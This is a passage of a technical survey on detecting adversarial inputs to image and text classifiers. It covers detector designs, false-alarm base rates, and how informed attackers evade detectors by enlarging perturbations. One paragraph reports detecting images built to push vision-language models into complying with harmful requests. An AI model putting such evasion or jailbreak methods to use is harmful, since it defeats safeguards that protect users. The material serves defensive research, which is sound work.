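*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects adversarial images without using the classifier under attack. It reduces each image to 51 numbers: nine describe its spatial frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, two its edges and texture, and one its distance from a set of genuine images. A small conventional classifier, which must be trained on adversarial examples, then uses these numbers to separate genuine from adversarial images.

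Accuracy on attacks left out of training ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. The lowest figure came from a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner inputs and tested on DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial ImageNet images. Its AUROC in that test was 0.992, so it ranked the images almost perfectly, but its threshold didn't suit the new attack. The paper's averages are harder to interpret because they include a mixed test set containing the training attack.

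Detectors trained and tested on the same attack reached a surprisingly high accuracy of 99.7% on Yang and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner inputs, while Li and colleagues' pixel detector did no better than guessing on that attack. Yang and colleagues' attack may have made larger changes. Their adversarial images may also have gone through different processing from the genuine ones, such as an extra rounding or resizing step, which the detector learned to recognise. Passing genuine images through the same steps with a perturbation of zero would test this second explanation.

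A detector needs one rule that separates all genuine images from all attacked ones. The theory in the paper shows only that a linear rule can separate an image from its attacked version, which is true of any two different points, so it doesn't establish whether the detectors work on new attacks or data.

Yang and colleagues also tested images designed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit, so larger perturbations were easier to detect. They trained the detector on some of these images and tested it on the rest, so the attack wasn't new to it.

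Yang and colleagues also compared FeatureLens directly with a counter-attack detector, a later version of the one by Zhao and colleagues. The counter-attack detector's accuracy was 90% to 92% on attacks from its training set and averaged about 84% in the transfer tests, where the best version of FeatureLens averaged about 95%. But the counter-attack detector's results changed with the training attack, so Yang and colleagues must have used a version that learns from attacks. They don't appear to have tested the version that needs only genuine inputs, which can't lose accuracy from a mismatch between training and test attacks.

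| Detector | Uses closeness to the boundary? | Use of attack examples | Comparison with a counter-attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLT (*A Few Large Shifts*) | Partly, through the entropy weight | Not needed for fitting | Only with Yu and colleagues', which counts attack steps |
| Compression (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas) | No | Checking the threshold | None |
| FeatureLens (Yang and colleagues) | No | Training | Yes |

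None of the main tests of these three detectors includes a visible patch.

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) trains several "student" networks to imitate a pre-trained network on genuine images, then flags inputs on which the students fail to do so. Rojas expects this method to work best on large perturbations, whereas a detector based on closeness should work best on small ones. The method outperformed three other detectors on two of four datasets.

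In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare an input's features at successive layers with the average features of each class. They detected 80.3% of inputs from a fixed-budget attack on CIFAR-10. They say the method uses no prior information about attacks, but they chose its threshold using both genuine and adversarial images. When they replaced the labels of only the flagged images, accuracy on genuine images fell from 92.0% to 82.8%, so the detector must have flagged at least 9% of the genuine images.

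### Several attacks at once

An attacker can make several adversarial versions of one image and use whichever gets past the detector. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, count a detector as successful on an image only if it catches every version that fools the classifier.

Testing a detector against several attacks at once is demanding because it must score the genuine image below every adversarial version. A detector that gave random, independent scores to one genuine image and 13 adversarial versions would score the genuine image lowest with probability 1/14, so its AUROC would be about 0.07 rather than 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on the natural statistics of images had an AUROC of 0.09 against up to 13 simultaneous attacks.

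Granese and colleagues combine several existing detectors instead of training a new one. Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities that the detectors give for an input being adversarial. The combined probability q should be good whichever detector is the right one to trust, so they solve

minimise over q the largest of KL(p₁‖q), KL(p₂‖q), …

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the penalty for using q when p is correct:

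KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The solution, q, is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with weights recomputed for each input. If two detectors give 0.9 and 0.5, q is about 0.715, the value at which both penalties equal 0.10. If one detector gives 0.9 and three others give 0.1, q is 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.3.

With only two possible answers, q depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities, so three detectors that miss an attack can't outweigh one that detects it. But one badly calibrated detector can have just as much influence.

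*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) combines a pool of detectors to minimise the largest regret across the pool, where regret is the extra penalty compared with knowing which detector to trust. For every attack available to the attacker, the pool must contain at least one effective detector. The method doesn't guarantee any particular recall, and if all the detectors are wrong, the combination is wrong too.

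For an attack outside the known set, they prove a weaker result:

error on the new attack ≤ error on the known attacks + d + difference in correct labels

Here d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the known and new attacks give to any set of inputs, so it can be as high as 2. If a test recognises 95% of the new attack's inputs and mistakes 5% of the known attacks' inputs for them, then d is at least 1.8 and the bound allows an error rate above 100%. The bound is useful only when the new attack produces nearly the same inputs as the known ones.

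The 2023 experiments show how much the pool of detectors matters. All four detectors were trained on CIFAR-10 PGD inputs with an L-infinity budget of 0.125 and used only the classifier's scores as input. The test used a ResNet-18 with 93.3% accuracy.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 attacks, L-infinity budget of 0.125 | 0.89 | 41% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.86 | 49% |
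| Small rotations and shifts | 0.83 | 52% |
| DeepFool | 0.82 | 55% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 0.25 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.53 | 92% |

The combination is nearly useless against Carlini-Wagner, the attack that counter-attacks detect most reliably. It also does much worse on PGD with a small L2 budget than with a large one. At a budget of 2, its AUROC is 0.92. The four detectors probably learned to recognise inputs far inside the wrong class. Adding a counter-attack detector could fix this, since the method accepts any detector that outputs a probability.

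### Text

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by 0.001, and subtracting one sentence from another doesn't give a meaningful length. Text attacks use yes-or-no constraints instead of a norm. In Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, an adversarial text x* made from x must satisfy

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and Cᵢ(x, x*) = 1 for every constraint i

One constraint might require each replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original. Another might require a language model to rate the original and altered sentences as similar in meaning. Any text that meets the constraints is acceptable, so the attacker doesn't have to find the smallest change.

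Attacked texts still tend to end up near a decision boundary, because common attacks replace words or characters one at a time and stop when the class changes. Yin and colleagues measure closeness to the boundary by the gap between the two highest class probabilities. This gap can be large even if the attack stops as soon as the class changes, because a single replacement can shift the probabilities a lot. For example, if a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and changing "good" to "decent" lowers the probability of positive from 0.6 to 0.1, the attack stops with a gap of 0.8.

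They separated the two cases by making far-boundary texts, continuing the attack until the wrong class reached a set probability. This was 0.9 for two sets of reviews and one of news articles, and 0.7 for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They chose these values so that the classifier's average confidence was about the same on attacked and genuine texts.

The extra changes barely affected quality. Human raters scored how well attacked film reviews kept their meaning, giving ordinary attacks 3.96 out of 5 and far-boundary attacks 3.90. Ordinary attacks had 1.12 times as many grammatical errors as the original text, and far-boundary attacks had 1.13 times as many. For images, a larger confidence margin requires a larger perturbation, but these constraints still allowed attacks to go much further past the decision boundary.

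Existing detectors did much worse on far-boundary texts. One of them mostly caught attacks with a small gap between the top two probabilities, even though it models the distribution of genuine texts in the network's features and so might be expected to measure distance from the data. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on far-boundary texts was between 31% and 48%.

Yin and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, because flagging half of all texts at random would give an F1 of 50%. That comparison is misleading if the threshold allowed a 10% false positive rate, as in their main experiments. At that rate, random flagging gives an F1 of 17%, and the reported scores correspond to a recall of 20% to 35%. The detector had become weak, but its AUROC was still 0.73 to 0.85, which means it ranked attacked texts above genuine ones more often than not.

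Their own detector, ADDMU, makes two measurements:

- It runs the network ten times with a random fifth of its internal units switched off and records how much the class probabilities vary.
- It hides 10% to 40% of the words at random in 100 copies of the text, and records how much probability the predicted class loses on average. (For the sentence-pair task, it uses 25 copies and hides 10%.)

ADDMU converts each result into a p-value, the share of genuine texts with a result at least as extreme, and combines the two p-values. If they are 0.05 and 0.04 and the measurements are independent, the combined p-value is about 0.014.

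Hiding up to 40% of the words changes the text a lot, so it can reveal a fragile prediction even when the text isn't close to a boundary. ADDMU beat the earlier detectors by 3.6 points of AUROC on ordinary attacks and 6.0 on far-boundary ones. It kept more than 90% of its performance when the attacks went further. However, Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on attacked texts, so it isn't fully attack-agnostic.

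### Audio

A digital recording is a list of numbers, so the usual norms can measure changes to it, and an attacker can make those changes very small. Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer's results on voice commands suggest that counter-attacks can work on sound.

An attacker who plays the sound through a loudspeaker has reason to push it further past the decision boundary, because echoes and background noise could undo a minimal perturbation. Hidden voice commands are even harder to detect with this approach, because the attacker may have no genuine recording to stay close to.

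### How many alarms are real?

Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 12%, close to the CIFAR-10 figures for EagleEye, by Ji and colleagues. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector catches 98 of the 100 attacks but also flags 11,988 genuine inputs, so only 0.8% of the inputs it flags are adversarial. The table shows the same calculation for lower false positive rates.

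| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 98 | 11,988 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 98 | 999 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 100 | 50% |

Even at a 1% false positive rate, ten out of eleven alarms are false. The general rule is

odds that an alarm is real = odds of an attack × recall / false positive rate

Halving the false positive rate doubles the odds that a flagged input is adversarial, while raising recall from 98% to 100% improves them by only 2%. A detector with slightly lower recall can therefore be much more useful if it rarely flags genuine inputs.

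Verifying a very low false positive rate also requires many genuine inputs. If a detector flags none of 3,000 independent genuine inputs, we can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. The EagleEye tests appear to have used far fewer.

*A Few Large Shifts* gives a rule for setting the threshold. Sort the scores of n genuine inputs from lowest to highest and use the score at position

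k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the desired false positive rate. For α = 0.1%, this needs at least 999 genuine inputs, and the threshold is then the highest of their scores. On CIFAR-10, a threshold from 5,000 images with a target of 5% flagged 5.6% of another 5,000.

The rule works only if later genuine inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. Under severe changes in the data, RLT flagged too many genuine images. Resetting the threshold on images from the new source returned the false positive rate to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases tested. An operator who doesn't notice such a change can lose most of a detector's value. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of alarms that are real in the example falls from 8.9% to 1.9%.

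## What does it cost an informed attacker to evade such a detector?

An attacker who knows that a detector flags inputs close to the decision boundary can evade it by pushing the input further past the boundary. In published tests, this often took a perturbation more than twice as large as the smallest one that crosses the boundary, but in principle it can take one only a few per cent larger.

A detector rules out some perturbations and adds no new ones, so the smallest one that works is at least as large as it would be without the detector. How much larger it is, if at all, depends on the detector, its threshold and the image.

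### EagleEye's dilemma

The obvious way to evade EagleEye is to keep perturbing the input after its class has changed, until its adversarial radius is as large as a genuine input's. Ji and colleagues estimate that this takes a perturbation of about 2ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the adversarial radius of the genuine input. Reaching the class boundary takes ρ(x), and getting equally far past it takes at least ρ(x) more. They equate this total with the distance between two genuine inputs, which people can usually tell apart, and conclude that the attacker must choose between an input that EagleEye flags and one that a person or another detector would notice.

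To test this, they raised the perturbation limit for their four attacks to four times its usual value. JSMA and its variant could change up to 448 pixels, and FGSM and Huang's attack could change each pixel by up to 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how often each attack produced an adversarial input with a radius comparable to the original's.

| Data | FGSM | Huang's attack | JSMA | JSMA variant |
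|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.8% | 5.4% | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.0% | 8.8% | 57.2% | 20.6% |
| SVHN | 25.2% | 8.4% | 72.8% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, even the most successful attack failed on over 40% of the inputs. Ji and colleagues put the success rate below 40% on every dataset, which is true of the average over the four attacks, but JSMA succeeded on almost three quarters of the SVHN inputs. Most of the attacks that succeeded on SVHN needed more than 2.5 times the perturbation of the ordinary attack. Making an ordinary adversarial input and then changing it at random also led to much larger perturbations.

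These tests probably make evasion look harder than it is. None of the four attacks searches for an input with a large radius. FGSM and Huang's attack compute a gradient only once, so they can only go further in the same direction, and their failures may be due more to the attacks' limits than to the defence. The goal was also stricter than evasion requires, since EagleEye passes an input whose probe is about 1.5 times those of its shadow inputs, whether or not its radius matches the original's. The results show only which inputs reached the desired radius, not which ones EagleEye flagged.

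The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because they allowed very large perturbations. Moving every pixel by 1 on this scale can turn any image a uniform grey, so some of the successful inputs may have looked badly damaged.

### Is twice the minimum a visible change?

The argument's weak point is its claim that 2ρ(x) is the distance between two genuine inputs. Ji and colleagues measured something close to this for JSMA and its variant, dividing the size of each perturbation by the distance from the genuine input to the nearest genuine input of the target class. Most of the ratios were below 1%. Such a perturbation would stay below 2% of that distance if doubled, and below 2.5% if multiplied by 2.5.

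If two genuine inputs in different classes both have radius ρ, the regions within ρ of each can't overlap, so the inputs are at least 2ρ apart. The measured ratios suggest they can be a hundred times farther apart.

Whether a doubled perturbation is visible depends on how the attacker distributes it. Roth and colleagues measured a mean L2 distance of 0.27 from genuine CIFAR-10 images to the boundary, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation twice that size, 0.54, changes each of an image's 3,072 values by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly. The PGD attack in the same experiment could change each value by up to 8 levels, and it already left images farther from the boundary than genuine ones.

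JSMA sets each pixel it chooses to an extreme value, so every additional pixel can appear as a bright or dark speck. This makes the dilemma more convincing for this kind of attack, but the dilemma still depends on a person or another detector checking for visible changes.

### A fixed threshold costs less than double

An attacker doesn't have to match the genuine input's radius if the detector only asks for a radius of at least t. The smallest perturbation that satisfies such a detector is never less than ρ(x) + t, which can be shown in three steps:

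1. Every point closer than ρ(x) to the genuine input x has the original class.
2. If an adversarial input x′ has a radius of at least t, every point closer than t to x′ has the new class.
3. If x and x′ were less than ρ(x) + t apart, some point on the line between them would satisfy both conditions and would need two classes at once.

This holds in L1, L2 and L-infinity, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the result is still a valid image, a perturbation of exactly ρ(x) + t is enough. In the linear example, where ρ is 4, an attacker facing t = 1 needs a perturbation of 5 instead of 4, an increase of 25%. To match the genuine point's radius, the attacker would need a perturbation of 8.

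The defender could raise t, but the detector would then flag more genuine inputs. Any genuine input x that passes has a radius ρ(x) of at least t, so ρ(x) + t is at most 2ρ(x). If the boundary is flat, an attacker starting from such an input therefore needs a perturbation at most twice as large as the smallest one that reaches the boundary, and usually less than twice as large.

We can estimate how much less by again assuming that the logarithms of genuine radii are normally distributed. The table gives the extra perturbation for an image with the median radius when the defender sets t to produce a given false positive rate.

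| One standard deviation multiplies the radius by | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 32% | 41% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5% |

A low false positive rate therefore lets an attacker evade the detector with little extra perturbation when genuine radii vary as widely as they do on CIFAR-10. The required perturbation grows by a large factor only for images that were already very easy to attack. For an image with a radius of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, it grows from 0.1 to 1.1.

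The bound of ρ(x) + t depends on the detector measuring the true radius. In practice the detector has to estimate the radius, and Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER shows that an estimate can be far too high. An adversarial input with an overestimated radius could pass with a smaller perturbation. Curved boundaries can require a larger one, since a real network may have no point at distance ρ(x) + t from x that is far enough from every other class. Yu and colleagues' detector tries to exploit the attacker's move away from the boundary by also rejecting inputs that are too hard to move into another class.

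### Zhao and colleagues' own adaptive tests

Zhao and colleagues considered two ways around *Attack as Defense*, which counts the steps that a counter-attack needs. The first is to add the step count to the attack's objective. They dismissed this without testing it, because the count has no gradient and an attacker without gradients would have to run a whole counter-attack at every step. The second is to raise a smoother quantity that tends to increase the count. They tested one such quantity, the confidence margin κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack, on 100 images from each dataset.

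| κ | MNIST, L2 length | MNIST, counter-attack steps | CIFAR-10, L2 length | CIFAR-10, counter-attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 10.4 | 0.52 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 20.3 | 0.67 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 31.3 | 0.82 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 2.53 | 42.6 | 0.99 | about 34 |

The step count rises much faster than the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, making the perturbation 12% longer multiplies the number of steps by ten. In the efficiency tests described earlier, the detector that used BIM as its counter-attack accepted CIFAR-10 images as clean if they needed about 35 steps or more. At κ = 8, attacked images nearly reach that number with perturbations 2.4 times the minimum size. The MNIST threshold was 122 steps. If the trend in the table continues, an attacker would reach it at a κ of about 23, also with a perturbation about 2.4 times the minimum. These estimates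 are rough because the networks and settings differed.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the attack with κ from 0 to 20 against combinations of defences. On MNIST, the second defence was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce genuine images. It flags an input if its reproduction differs too much from the input. On CIFAR-10, the second defence was adversarial training, which makes the classifier itself harder to fool. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the contribution of each defence separated.

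| Data | κ | No defence | Counter-attack only | Second defence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 100% | 0% | about 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | 15 | 100% | 0% | Not stated | 0% |
| MNIST | 20 | 100% | about 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Not tested | Not tested | 21% | at most 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 or more | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

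On MNIST, the counter-attack accounted for nearly all of the detection, and the autoencoder made a difference only at the highest confidence. But the test stopped at κ = 20, roughly where the first inputs began to evade detection and a little short of the estimate of 23. At that point, the perturbation was about twice the minimum and less than half the L2 limit of 8.4, so the attacker could have more than doubled it. The autoencoder would probably catch many of the larger perturbations, but the attack was not designed to fool it, so the test was adaptive only towards the counter-attack.

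The CIFAR-10 result depends more on adversarial training. At low confidence, the counter-attack detector accounts for the whole drop from 72% to 0%. At high confidence, the trained network stops every attack within the L2 limit of 1.6, with or without the detector. The two work well together because the trained network forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation for each unit of confidence, so the attacker reaches the L2 limit before the step count looks normal. There is no result for the counter-attack detector alone on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though the first table suggests that such a network would need the detector most.

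### Other measurements of the attacker's cost

The clearest way to measure how hard a detector is to evade is to find the smallest perturbation that fools both it and the classifier. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) did this in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* for a detector that flags an input if few genuine training images of the same class lie near it in the network's last hidden layer. They also trained the network with reverse cross-entropy, which teaches it to give the true class the lowest probability and all other classes equal probabilities, then reverses the signs of the scores. This draws genuine images closer together in the last hidden layer, which leaves less room for adversarial inputs to fall among them.

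The informed attacker tried to make each adversarial input look more typical than half of the genuine training images. On an ordinary network this worked for at least 99% of the inputs. On the specially trained network it worked for 88% on CIFAR-10 but only 23% on MNIST. The average smallest perturbation, measured as a typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, also rose:

- on CIFAR-10, from 1.26 to 3.89, about three times as much
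- on MNIST, from 17.12 to 31.59, a little less than twice as much

Pang and colleagues describe the resulting noise as clearly visible, but its average for CIFAR-10 is less than half of the 8 levels that many standard tests allow attackers. The comparison is between two training methods with the same detector, so the increase comes from the training rather than from having a detector.

Recent attacks often target the detector's score directly. *Learning to Verify* (2026) used such attacks on a new detector and each comparison detector, with images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, whose photographs are somewhat larger. When the new detector's training included these attacks, 53.8% of adversarial inputs in a PGD test still evaded it. Without that training, 99.8% did, and AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01, meaning that the detector almost always scored adversarial inputs as more genuine than genuine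 ones. The attack went further than evasion required while staying within the perturbation limit.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies a somewhat different setting, in which large perturbations leave the predicted class unchanged. There, an informed attacker reduced a feature-distance detector's recall from 100% to 0% without making the perturbation noticeably larger.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still defends the dilemma, for detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a user's series of queries. An adaptive attack called OARS produced adversarial images despite the detector, but only by adding substantial noise, which the paper considers to defeat the purpose of the attack. The paper also argues that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large perturbations. The experiment with OARS can't establish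 that, for the same reason that JSMA's failures can't establish it for EagleEye.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) reports that independent evaluations have completely defeated many published detectors. For that reason, *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

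Tramèr also proved a result that lets a reader judge a detection claim without running any attack. Treat the classifier and the detector as one system that outputs either a class or "reject". Call the system robust on a genuine input x with true class y, at distance ε, if it does two things:

- it outputs y for x itself
- for every input within ε of x, it outputs either y or "reject"

The first condition rules out a system that simply rejects everything. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂, it proceeds as follows:

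1. If the original system outputs a class for x̂, output that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't reject, and output the class of that one.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every input where the original system is robust at distance ε. The proof starts with a genuine input x on which the original system is robust, and any x̂ that an attacker chooses within ε/2 of x.

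Suppose first that the system doesn't reject x̂. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the only class the system can output is y, so the new classifier is right.

Now suppose that the system rejects x̂. The search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may of course find some other accepted input x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

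so x′ is also within ε of x. The system doesn't reject x′, so it must output y. The new classifier is therefore right whichever accepted input it finds, and it never has to guess.

So the new classifier is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of genuine inputs as the system with the detector is at ε. It is also at least as accurate on unaltered inputs, because it copies every class that the system outputs.

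The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. A sender who repeats each bit three times transmits either 000 or 111. It takes three flipped bits to turn one valid word into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two flips but can correct only one, by choosing the valid word closest to what arrived.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. It looks for an accepted input among all the points in a ball with thousands of dimensions, and for a neural network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one. The label recovery described earlier is similar, but it stops at the first change of class and isn't guaranteed to find the right class.

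### What the reduction implies for strong claims

Tramèr argues that even an inefficient robust classifier would be surprising, although people show that robust classification is possible, because current classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. The reduction needs no additional training data, and it uses the extra computation only when classifying an input. The argument would weaken if someone found a way to achieve robustness through more computation alone.

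To compare published detectors with the best classifiers of the time, Tramèr used the bound

accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − miss rate − classifier's error rate

The claimed results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known one. The table shows four of the detectors discussed in earlier sections.

| Detector | Data and distance ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
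|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Two criteria (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L-infinity of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Most of the 14 claims rest on a few fixed attacks, so stronger attacks would probably have given lower numbers. An adaptive test has the same problem if its attack is weak. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 4. The classifier's error was 5%, the miss rate 19% and the false positive rate 20%. Together, these rates imply an accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier managed 10%.

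The same calculation works for the detectors in this section. EagleEye's limit for FGSM and Huang's attack corresponds to 32/255 on the usual scale. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error is 15%, and EagleEye has about 11% false positives and misses up to 6% of attacks. These results would imply a classifier that is right about 69% of the time at 16/255, half that limit, but the best classifier reached only 44% at the smaller distance of 13/255. So EagleEye's figures can't be a good guide to how well it detects the worst possible attack.

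For the MNIST combination of counter-attack and autoencoder, an attack success rate of 0% within an L2 distance of 8.4 would imply a classifier with close to 90% accuracy at 4.2, if the autoencoder causes few false alarms. The best classifier Tramèr considered had 72% accuracy at 2.1 and 0% at 4.45. Such distances are also very large for handwritten digits. Tramèr notes that 8.9 is well above the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change a digit that much can often submit what is in effect a genuine image of another digit, which no detector should flag.

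A detector that passes this check may still be easy to evade. The log-odds test passes because the claim made for it is modest enough, but the bound is not evidence that the claim is true.

### Why a detector can still raise the cost

The reduction limits how much a detector can add, but still allows it to double the perturbation an attacker needs. For a genuine image with a radius of 0.27, the existing classifier is already robust at any smaller distance. If a detector forces the attacker to use a perturbation of 0.54 on that image, the implied classifier is robust up to 0.27, which is no improvement. Only a detector that more than doubled the required perturbation for most images would imply a better classifier than the one it protects.

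Tramèr also proved the converse, by constructing a detector that achieves the doubling. It rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that a given classifier labels differently, so it is the fixed-threshold detector from above with t = ε/2. If a genuine input's radius is greater than ε/2, the attacker must perturb it by more than ε/2 + ε/2 = ε to evade the detector. But the detector also rejects every genuine input with a smaller radius. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 79% at ε/2, so the detector would accept and correctly classify only 79% of unaltered images. It must also compute the radius exactly, which is as hard as the search in the first construction.

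Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, show that this factor of two is attainable in practice. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector guarantees 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures are 33% and 32%. Both detectors run efficiently, but their guaranteed accuracy is low.

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) gives a theoretical guarantee for learning with a rejection option, but the number of training examples required can still grow exponentially with the complexity of the classifiers under consideration. That number grows only linearly if the system can also see the unlabelled test inputs before it classifies them.

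The reduction doesn't address the attacker's time or number of queries, which a detector may increase even if the perturbation stays small. It also doesn't apply to visible patches, because they are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and this measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs.

It also treats the rejection of an altered input as a success, however small the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives each rejection a penalty that can depend on the size of the perturbation, and scores the defender by the worst result an attacker can cause, whether a rejection or a misclassification. Rejections matter because some attackers only want to stop a system from accepting a genuine input, and a detector makes that easier. In the linear example with t = 1, evading the detector takes a perturbation of 5, but moving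 the genuine point close enough to the boundary to trigger a rejection takes only 3. Without the detector, the attacker would need 4 to prevent a correct classification.
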